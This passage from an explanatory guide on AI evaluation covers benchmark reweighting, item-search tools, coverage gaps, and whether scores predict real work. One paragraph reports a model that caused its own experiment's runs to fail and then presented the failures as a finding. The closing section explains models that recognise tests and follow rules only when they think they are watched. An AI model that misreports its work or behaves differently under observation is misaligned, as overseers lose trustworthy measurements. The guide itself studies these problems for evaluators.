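| Python | 20% | 180 | 85% |
| Go | 80% | 20 | 50% |

To estimate M's success rate on its own work, the firm multiplies the success rate in each language by that language's share of its jobs and adds the results:

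0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 85% = 57%

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty in the two languages:

1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.2² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 180) ≈ 18 percentage points

The firm should therefore expect a success rate of about 57%, but anything from 39% to 75% is plausible. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 Go items. If M kept solving about half of the Go items, the firm would need roughly 40 more to narrow the range to 10 points either side of the estimate.

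The calculation requires separate results for each language. If the firm knew only that M had solved 163 of the 200 items, M might have solved all the Go items or none, and the estimate for the firm's work could be anywhere from 18% to 96%.

Reweighting corrects only for the mix of languages. It assumes that within each language, the benchmark items are like the firm's jobs in difficulty, size and type. If the Go items involve writing short functions and the firm's jobs involve changing a large payment system, 57% is probably too high. The calculation also assumes that M will have similar tools and instructions at the firm, that the firm judges success by a similar standard, and that Go's 80% share will stay about the same. The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which items the benchmark included, so it does not account for errors in these assumptions.

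### Searching for relevant items with BenchBrowser

Sorting thousands of items by hand is slow, and the evaluator may not know which benchmarks to look in. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem. The user describes an intended use in ordinary language, and the tool returns matching items from roughly 20 benchmarks in about five seconds.

BenchBrowser first uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to rewrite the description of the intended use as three short sample items, in formats such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. It does this because test items rarely name the skill they test. For example, a question about whom "she" refers to won't contain "pronoun resolution". For "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia", one sample was a question about which factor contributes most to territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

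The tool then looks for real items that resemble the samples. Another model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. BenchBrowser compares the embeddings of the samples with those of about 70,000 benchmark items, retrieves the nearest ones and merges them into a single ranked list. GPT-5 mini then removes items that are clearly off topic. This filter is deliberately lenient because Diddee and colleagues think users should decide what is relevant.

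Precision is the share of the top 20 results that GPT-5 mini judged at least partly relevant. The table compares BenchBrowser's sample items with three simpler search methods, all followed by the same filter.

| Kind of use | Example | Sample items | User's own words | Keyword search | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Law | 0.890 | 0.763 | 0.529 | 0.304 |
| Skills | Creative writing | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.654 | 0.310 |
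| Applications | Tips for winter gardening | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.320 | 0.045 |

Writing sample items helps with broad topics and skills but not with specific applications, which are often what someone deploying a system cares about. About 30% of random items also met the standard for relevance for topics and skills, so that standard is loose. Because the same model wrote the samples, filtered the results and judged them, Diddee and colleagues repeated the judging with a Google model. Its precision scores correlated well with the originals (0.795), but it rated 49% of items as fully relevant, compared with 57% originally.

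The tool can still miss relevant items despite its high precision. Recall, which is meant to measure the share of expected items that a search finds, was at most 0.42 on the topics. Diddee and colleagues attribute this to overlapping subjects, because a college chemistry question counts as a miss in a search for high-school chemistry even if it would be useful. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't conclude from one unsuccessful search that a benchmark has no items on a subject.

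### The practitioners' check

Diddee and colleagues also asked ten people with experience in language technology to judge the results. Three of them rated each of the top 20 items for 71 uses as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant, which gave 4,260 judgments. Counting a partly relevant item as half, the average relevance was 0.96 for topics, 0.80 for skills and 0.74 for applications. These averages probably overstate the tool's precision, because the 30 uses in these three groups were those with the highest precision according to GPT-5 mini. For 21 new uses that practitioners had suggested, the average was 0.70, close to the model's 0.67. For another 20 uses, each based on an existing benchmark, people's ratings averaged 0.58 and the model's averaged 0.88.

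The practitioners often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.10 and 0.29 in the five groups, where 0 is what chance would produce. The lowest figure, for topics, is less worrying because the average rating was 0.96. At least 92% of the ratings must therefore have been "relevant", so two people would agree at least 85% of the time by chance, which makes a high corrected score hard to reach. This doesn't explain the low agreement on the new uses, which was 0.13 although the ratings were much more mixed.

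Most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partly relevant", but some were about what the intended use meant. For detecting emotional support in conversations, the tool returned an item that involved classifying the last message in a group chat as negative, neutral or positive. One practitioner considered the item relevant because it involved detecting emotions, but another rejected it because recognising an emotion is different from recognising support.

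Low agreement means that evaluators can use the tool to find candidate items but not to determine how many of them cover a claim. Before searching, the evaluator should write down what makes an item relevant, with examples of borderline cases. At least two people who know the work should then independently apply this rule to the results. If they still disagree about many items, the evaluator can count coverage twice, once with the items everyone accepts and once with the items at least one person accepts. A gap that appears in both counts is a safe finding. If a gap appears only in the stricter count, the claim probably needs a clearer definition of the task.

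### Gaps within a skill

To find gaps in coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad capabilities and had a language model suggest variants of each that differed in one respect, such as the programming language. They measured the share of retrieved items that GPT-5 mini rated fully relevant. For writing a function, the share was 0.867 for Python, 0.741 for C++, 0.286 for Java and 0.100 for Go. For debugging, it was 0.867 for syntax errors, 0.393 for security flaws and 0.269 for memory leaks. A keyword search that required the name of the variant gave similar patterns, so the tool's search method is unlikely to be the only cause of the differences.

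These figures are shares of the search results, so the Python figure doesn't mean that 86.7% of the coding items are in Python. The share could be the same whether the database held a few dozen suitable Python items or 10,000. A low share is more informative. If the database had many good Go items, they should have filled the top of the list, so either it has few or the search missed them.

The gap also applies only to the benchmarks in the tool's database, where the only one devoted to programming is HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Other benchmarks, such as Multi-SWE-bench, contain Go tasks. The software firm should look at those before paying for new tasks.

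### Relevant items that reverse a ranking

Diddee and colleagues next tested whether relevant items produce the same model ranking as a dedicated benchmark. They chose uses that already had a dedicated benchmark and for which people had rated the items BenchBrowser retrieved at least partly relevant on average. For each use, they ranked eight small open models on the benchmark and again on the retrieved items.

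They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. To allow for sampling error, they also drew random subsets of each dedicated benchmark, about as large as the retrieved sets, and compared the subsets' rankings with the full benchmark's.

For some uses, the retrieved items ranked the models much as the dedicated benchmark did. For others, τ was close to zero or negative, even though random subsets of the benchmark mostly ranked the models similarly, so small samples can't easily explain the largest differences. After reading the items, Diddee and colleagues identified three causes.

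| Cause | Intended use | Item from the dedicated benchmark | Retrieved item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different format or scoring | Learning about the Hindu religion | Multiple-choice question about which god is associated with a flying elephant | Text to complete about how to study ancient Hinduism |
| Different idea of the skill | Solving puzzles | Counting coloured objects in a row | Helping a beginner with a crossword |
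| Recall or a set exercise versus use in context | Writing programs | Checking whether any two numbers in a list are close together | Responding to a situation in a coding interview |

In the first case, models that ranked at the top on the dedicated questions could rank almost at the bottom on the retrieved ones. Items within a retrieved set can also be scored differently. Some have one correct answer, while on others a model succeeds only if a judge prefers its answer to another model's.

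The explanations are plausible, but they come from reading examples. To confirm them, someone would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by asking the same questions about Hinduism in both formats. Larger models might also be less sensitive to format than the eight tested.

The reversals still show why evaluators need more than a matching subject to assign items to parts of a task. An evaluator should also record what the system has to produce and how the benchmark scores it. When two sets of items give conflicting results, the claim determines which set matters. For example, a puzzle magazine that wants an assistant for its readers should give more weight to the crossword item than to the one about coloured objects.

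### Coverage of real jobs

Evaluators who want to support claims about work in general need a list of kinds of work and skills that covers the whole economy. For *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, as their list. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, sampled the larger ones, and had GPT-5 assign each sampled task to fields of work and to skills. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two people agreed on about 90% of the assignments.

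Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks include very few tasks from several other fields in which people work largely on computers.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Only about 58 of the 19,179 examples counted involve legal work, and these are spread across different kinds of legal task. The benchmarks concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and contain little that involves interacting with other people.

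Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report that the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the skill categories, but a category counts as covered if it has a single task. Many of the categories also don't distinguish digital from physical work, so a computer task can count as covering a skill that most workers use with their hands. An evaluator should therefore check how many items each category has, as well as the percentage of categories covered.

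An item can also belong to the right occupation without representing the job well. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that 27% of the tasks required only one skill, whereas real work usually combines several. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve more of this complexity in *AlphaEval* by building its 94 tasks from the needs of seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. The requests leave some requirements unstated, the information is scattered across documents such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and specialists helped decide what counts as good work.

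The best combination of model and agent software scored 64.41 out of 100 on these tasks. Average results ranged from 30 in human resources to 62 in technology research, so an overall score would mislead a company that wanted help with hiring. The scores don't show which features made the tasks difficult, and newer models may do better, but the features are still a useful checklist for reading benchmark items. If the firm's customers send vague requests and the items all contain complete specifications, the benchmark omits part of the job.

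### Coverage of the risks in the EU code of practice

The European Union has published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four systemic risks that developers must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
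- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It also lists model capabilities and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways, that could contribute to these risks.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the questions, each of which could belong to several categories. On 597 questions that experts had also classified, its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The final text of the code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, so anyone reusing the results should check the additions.

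| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting changes to its goals | 15 |
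| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers exaggerate coverage. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, but its test has only about 14,000. The larger number matches MMLU's full download, which consists mostly of practice questions from other datasets. The classification also inflates coverage. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the hallucination questions just test factual knowledge, and that most of the questions about several media are text describing something visual. The model also assigned 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for a set of academic questions.

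Coverage of a whole risk depends even more on how researchers define its parts. Prandi and colleagues count hallucination, bias and several other categories as components of harmful manipulation, so they report that 88.2% of the questions cover it. Only 0.3% of the questions are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving.

The zeros are more reliable, but they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose from the benchmarks that developers commonly report, added Humanity's Last Exam, and left out more specialised tests such as SecureBio, which covers biological risks. Their own survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used SecureBio. The 17 CBRN questions are therefore good evidence that a high MMLU score is little guide to weapons risks, but they don't show that tests of those risks are missing altogether.

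Later reviews that include specialised benchmarks find fewer empty areas. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that most of its risk categories had at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. Nine were mainly about safety when several agents interact, a subject close to two of the zeros in the table. More specific gaps remained. For example, no benchmark tested whether long-running agents lose safety rules when they summarise earlier instructions, as they often do to save space. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that the 210 benchmarks it reviewed concentrate heavily on risks that researchers already know and understand. It recommends that each benchmark list the types of risk it leaves out.

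In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, with at least some items for each of the code's four risks. They linked each benchmark to specific harms and then the harms to the risks, which makes the reasoning easier to check. They warn that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably choose different benchmarks.

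Rewriting items to make memorised answers less useful can change what they test. In one check, a person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. An evaluator who adapts old items to fill a gap should check the new versions against the claim.

Test items can't cover some parts of a systemic risk. The code's list of risk sources includes the number of people who use a model, how the developer releases it, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Two developers could release models that give identical answers to every question and still create very different risks, so a claim about systemic risk also needs evidence about how people will use the model.

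## Testing whether scores predict performance elsewhere

Reweighting the benchmark gave the software firm an estimate of 57% for Model M, but this assumes that the benchmark's Go items resemble the firm's Go jobs. The firm can test whether benchmark scores predict success on its own work by giving real jobs to several systems and checking whether those with higher scores do better, and by how much.

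### Estimating the relation

The firm first chooses an outcome close to what the claim is about. If it wants to know how much of M's code it could use, a suitable outcome is the share of jobs on which its senior programmers accept the code. A second set of short exercises would be a poor choice because the firm would learn little about its own jobs, even though scores on the exercises would probably correlate well with the benchmark.

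Next, the firm collects the outcome for systems with a wide range of benchmark scores. Every system should get the same jobs, and the programmers shouldn't know which system wrote which code. Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, but it may miss the same problems as the systems it judges. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D design that a judge could detect only by opening the project file. A model that can't reliably operate the design software would miss it.

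Suppose the firm tests five systems and gets these invented results.

| System | Benchmark score | Jobs accepted | Prediction from the other four systems | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% | 17.0% | 2.0 |
| B | 50% | 24% | 21.7% | 2.3 |
| C | 60% | 27% | 29.5% | 2.5 |
| D | 70% | 38% | 34.6% | 3.4 |
| E | 80% | 41% | 44.0% | 3.0 |

The straight line that best fits all five systems is:

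share accepted = 0.66 × score − 10.6

A line usually fits the systems used to draw it better than it fits new ones. The firm therefore leaves out one system, fits the line to the other four, predicts the missing result, and repeats this for each system. The predictions in the table miss by 2.6 points on average. If the firm ignored the benchmark and guessed the average acceptance rate of the other four systems, it would miss by 10.5 points on average. The benchmark is therefore useful for predicting acceptance rates here, even though its scores are about twice as high.

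Leaving out one system at a time can still make the test too easy. If C and D are versions of the same model, the firm can largely predict D's result from C's, so it should leave out all versions of that model together. To support claims about future models, it should fit the line to the older systems and use it to predict the results of the newest.

### When only a few systems have outcome data

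Outcomes such as accepted code are hard to collect, so an evaluator may have them for only three or four systems. Even if scores and outcomes were unrelated, the two rankings of three systems would match one time in six. The chance is one in 24 for four systems and one in 120 for five.

A high correlation is also less informative when it is computed from few systems. The table shows the 95% interval for the true correlation when the observed correlation is 0.9.

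| Number of systems | Plausible range of the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

These ranges assume that scores and outcomes are roughly normally distributed and that the systems are independent. Models from one developer usually aren't independent, so ten models from two companies may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent models.

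Predictions for new systems are uncertain too. If a sixth system scores 75% on the benchmark, the firm's line predicts that programmers will accept 39% of its jobs. The five points lie close to the line, but because the line is based on only five systems, the 95% range for that prediction is about 31% to 47%.

The evaluator can widen the range of scores by adding older or weaker systems, which often cost little to run. This helps only if they follow the same relation between score and acceptance rate as the newer ones. Testing each system on more jobs makes its acceptance rate more precise but doesn't add systems to the comparison. An evaluator who tests five systems on 200 jobs each still has only five data points for predicting how a sixth will perform.

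If the firm cares only about system M, it may be better to test M directly than to predict its performance from benchmark scores. Trying M on 100 representative jobs would give its acceptance rate to within about 10 points, without any assumption about the benchmark. Predicting from scores is worthwhile when the firm has many systems to judge, or when new ones arrive faster than it can test them. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the observed result, for example that the higher-scoring systems did better among the five tested, and make no claim about new systems.

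### ImageNet and its replications

The ImageNet replication covers far more systems than most studies of this kind. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same public test pictures for almost ten years, so the scores might have reflected those particular pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site the original project had used, and included only pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers then checked the labels under the original instructions.

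Recht and colleagues ran a wide range of models on both tests, from methods that preceded modern neural networks to the best systems of 2018. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

| Model | Original test | New test | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
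| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |

The models' order hardly changed. PNASNet dropped to third place and a closely related model rose from fourth to first, but both got about 72.2% of the new images right. The line predicts the strong models' scores to within half a point but misses the Fisher vector model's score by five, so it is less reliable for unusual methods and very low scores.

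Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores. Chance is unlikely, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is only about one point. Researchers might also have adapted their models to the old test pictures, but later models had more opportunity for this and still lost less accuracy than earlier ones. AlexNet fell by 12.5 points and the later PNASNet by 10.7. The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues selected only the easiest candidate pictures, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

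The level of accuracy was therefore very sensitive to a small, unintended difference in how people chose the pictures. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the drop for the best model was equal to about five years of progress.

Freiesleben and Zezulka review further studies in which models kept a similar order on other datasets. In one, 16 ImageNet models ranked almost the same on other image tasks, including CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Models scored much lower on LAIONet, another collection of photographs, but their order was stable. A study of ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet, trained six well-known types of model on it from scratch and found improvements similar to those on ImageNet. Because these models were newly trained, this result supports a claim about the methods for building models.

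Even the rankings can support only limited claims. Small distortions of the pictures can reduce accuracy sharply, and the labels have become a problem as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that people comparing a model's answer with the original label by then preferred the model's answer on average, so a model could gain points by reproducing questionable labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more accurate models also make more human-like mistakes, which suggests real progress. But models also use features of the pictures that people don't notice, and ordinary annotators could no longer tell the best models' predictions from the official labels, so they couldn't judge whether further gains were meaningful.

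### Why comparisons can survive when levels do not

The ImageNet result is easier to understand if we write each model's score in the new setting as:

new score = a + b × old score + e

Here a and b are the same for every model, and e is the amount by which a particular model does better or worse than the line predicts. A claim about M's accuracy in the new setting requires a, b and M's own e. For a comparison between M and N, a cancels out. If b is positive, M stays ahead as long as:

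b × (M's old score − N's old score) > N's e − M's e

On ImageNet, the slope b was 1.11, so a model that led another by three points on the original test should lead by about 3.3 points on the new pictures. It would fall behind only if the other model's e was more than 3.3 points higher than its own. Most models were close to the line, so few changed rank.

It makes sense that e was small, because nearly all the models had learned from the same training pictures, the task was the same on both tests, and the new pictures came from the same source as the old ones. Language models differ much more in their training data and scaffolds, so a new task can suit one and not another. A claim that one language model will do better than another elsewhere therefore needs its own evidence and can't be based on the ImageNet results.

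### Correlations among closely matched systems

Even where the relation is strong, it may not help someone choose between the best systems. Suppose benchmark scores correlate 0.9 with success at real work across all models, but a buyer is interested only in leading models, whose scores spread a fifth as widely. The correlation within the narrower group is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

r is the correlation across all models, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation among all models. In this case:

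r′ = 0.9 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.04) ≈ 0.38

The correlation falls because the scores vary less while the other influences on the outcome vary as much as before. Across all models, differences in score account for 81% of the variation in outcomes and other influences account for 19%. Narrowing the spread of scores to a fifth of its original size divides the part that scores account for by 25, from 81 to about 3, and leaves the other 19 unchanged. Scores then account for about 15% of the remaining variation.

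If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 means that when two models are picked at random, the one with the higher score also has the better outcome about 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.38, this falls to about 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The fitted line still predicts each model's outcome as accurately as before, but the differences it predicts between leading models are small compared with its errors.

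The formula assumes that the same straight line applies to the narrower group, with the same scatter around it, and that the group was chosen by benchmark score alone. The same line no longer applies if the best models score close to 100%, where the test can't measure further improvement. The assumption about selection fails if the buyer's shortlist contains only models that other customers recommended, because those recommendations probably reflect the outcome as well as the score.

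In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models that share one network design but use different methods of learning from unlabelled pictures. They tested the models on the original ImageNet test, the version that Recht and colleagues built, and ImageNet Rendition, which contains pictures in unusual styles. The correlations in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

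| Models | ImageNet scores | Correlation with the recreated test | Correlation with Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 66.5% to 75.1% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| The top seven | 72.8% to 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.01 |

On the recreated test, the correlation hardly fell, because these models lay so close to the line that even small differences in score carried over. On Rendition, the ImageNet score did not help in choosing among the top seven. DINO, which ranked first on ImageNet, came seventh of the twelve, and MoCo rose from third to first. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.26 for the top seven on Rendition, but with so few models, the difference between that and the observed 0.01 could easily be chance.

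### Does the order hold for language models?

In BenchBrowser's ranking test, some small language models changed order between two sets of items on the same subject. Newer and larger models can also change order. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote an extension to it and kept the new tasks private.

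| Model | Original GDPval | Private extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The last four models were within 1.5 points of each other on the original tasks, so changes in their order are not surprising. Fable 5's rise is harder to explain, because it was 5.9 points behind the next-lowest model on the original tasks and came first on the new ones. The other models may have trained on the published tasks or similar ones, or the extension may require different skills. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a lead of several points on a public test will hold on private tasks.

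These figures cover only five models with similar scores, so they can't establish that rankings of language models are unreliable in general. A model that scores 30% on GDPval would probably also do worse than all five on the extension. The doubt applies to comparisons between models released within a few months of each other, which are the comparisons buyers and journalists make most often.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

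SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as successful if it passes automated tests. In a real software project, a maintainer also has to agree to merge it into the project's main code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how often maintainers would do so. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 fixes without knowing who or what had written each one. The fixes were written by five models released in 2024 and 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

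Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also had them judge 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treats 68% as the best achievable result and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Before this adjustment, the five models passed the tests on 56% of the problems on average, and the maintainers would have merged fixes for about 21%, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The adjustment reduced the gap to about 24 points. The gap appeared in all three projects. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem.

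The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 fixes and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. METR also counted every fix that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a check of 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Because the check was so small, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would reduce the gap to about 12 points.

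METR's study supports the conclusion that a model that passes the tests on 60% of problems should not be expected to write code that maintainers would merge without revision for 60% of them. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

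Differences between models' test results only partly matched differences in how often maintainers accepted their fixes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted many more of its fixes. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher. GPT-5 passed on 61, between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code was of noticeably lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. A buyer who wanted code that was ready to merge could not have learned about this difference in quality from the test results.

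### Epoch AI's comparison with its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

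A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the work. Staff would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The average also leaves out some of what models can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete acceptably on the first try.

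The results of the next round, in November 2026, differed more sharply from benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models were roughly tied on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Anyone who used the index to predict the quality of the models' work would have expected similar scores.

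One explanation is that an overall index can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores for the previous versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the index's software benchmarks. An evaluator interested in programming should use the software score. Different strengths probably aren't the full explanation, because these two previous versions had the same average on Epoch AI's tasks despite theirs.

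The number of tasks also matters. If the November round had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error for the average difference would be about 17 points. Results for individual tasks would show whether Fable 5.2 was better at nearly all of them or far better at a few.

GDPx, another test of professional work, puts the same models in a different order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. GDPx covers fields where its makers expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI used its own staff's tasks. "Better at real work" is therefore too vague a claim for either result to settle, and a law firm and a research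 group could reasonably choose different models.

### Different software and budgets

A relation between scores and outcomes holds for the set-up in which the evaluator measured it. Ndzomga found that predictions of agents' scores became less accurate when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. The scaffold can also change within a familiar benchmark. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. If a model's score rose between January and March, the new scaffold might be the reason. In that case, a line relating outcomes to January scores would predict too high an outcome from the March score.

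The best scaffold for a test depends on the claim. The Center for AI Safety runs each model in the strongest widely used scaffold for its family, which suits claims about what customers can get from each company's products. Running every model in the same scaffold separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but the result may not describe any product that people use. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI compares how often several models cause harm while operating a computer. The test used a generic scaffold without the extra protections that OpenAI's products normally have, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better with them. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer to competitors, but the measured rate of harm is not what customers should expect from OpenAI's products.

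The budget can even reverse a ranking. In a separate post on ways to measure agents, METR describes an agent's score as a curve that rises with spending. A single score is enough if the curve soon levels off, but otherwise the score depends on the evaluator's spending limit. Suppose model M solves 50% of tasks at $1 per task and 55% at $10, while model N solves 40% at $1 and 70% at $10. A benchmark with a $1 limit would rank M first, but a company willing to spend $10 per task should choose N. To predict which model will do better in use, the evaluator needs scores at about the user's budget.

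### Later versions

Developers often replace a model with a new version under almost the same name, and the relation found for the old version may not hold for the new one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October. If that round is comparable with the one a month later, a company that expected their successors to tie as well would have been wrong.

The relation can also shift gradually as developers learn to do well on a benchmark. In METR's study, the adjusted share of fixes that maintainers accepted rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. If this continued, a line fitted to older models would increasingly overestimate how many of a newer model's fixes maintainers would accept. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released,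 the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Evaluators can check whether benchmark scores still predict performance on real work by occasionally testing a few new systems on that work. If the new systems all fall on the same side of the fitted line, the relation between scores and performance has probably changed, and evaluators should refit the line before making further predictions. A single system below the line could just be unusual.

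### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Benchmark tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the model is sure to find it. Some models' written reasoning mentions these clues. Test recognition is a particular problem for claims about how a model tends to behave, because a model that follows rules when it recognises a test may not follow them otherwise.

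Suppose a model recognises a share q of the test tasks. It follows the rules on a share a of the tasks it recognises and on a share b of the others. Its score is:

score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If real tasks never look like tests to an agent, the rate that matters to users is b, how often it follows the rules on tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. If an agent follows the rules on 95% of test tasks, but recognises 60% of them as tests and always follows the rules on those, then b is 87.5%. The agent will therefore break the rules on one in eight real tasks, compared with one in 20 test tasks.

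This problem can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose M recognises 90% of the test tasks and N recognises 20%, and both always follow the rules on tasks they recognise. On the other tasks, M follows the rules 60% of the time and N 93%. M would score 96% and N about 94%, so the model that behaves far worse in use would get the higher score.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough idea of q, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Comparing the tasks on which the model mentioned a test with the rest is also misleading, because the obvious tests may be easier or harder in other ways. A better method is to run the same task in two versions that differ only in one clue, such as a placeholder company name in one and a realistic name in the other. If the model's behaviour changes, the score depends partly on recognition. If it doesn't,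 the model may still have recognised the test from another clue.

Tasks rebuilt from records of real use contain fewer clues that they are tests, though the evaluator has to remove private information without making the tasks look artificial. Checking a sample of the model's work after release avoids most of this problem. The firm could compare how often M breaks the firm's rules on actual jobs and in the test, provided M can't tell which jobs the firm will check.

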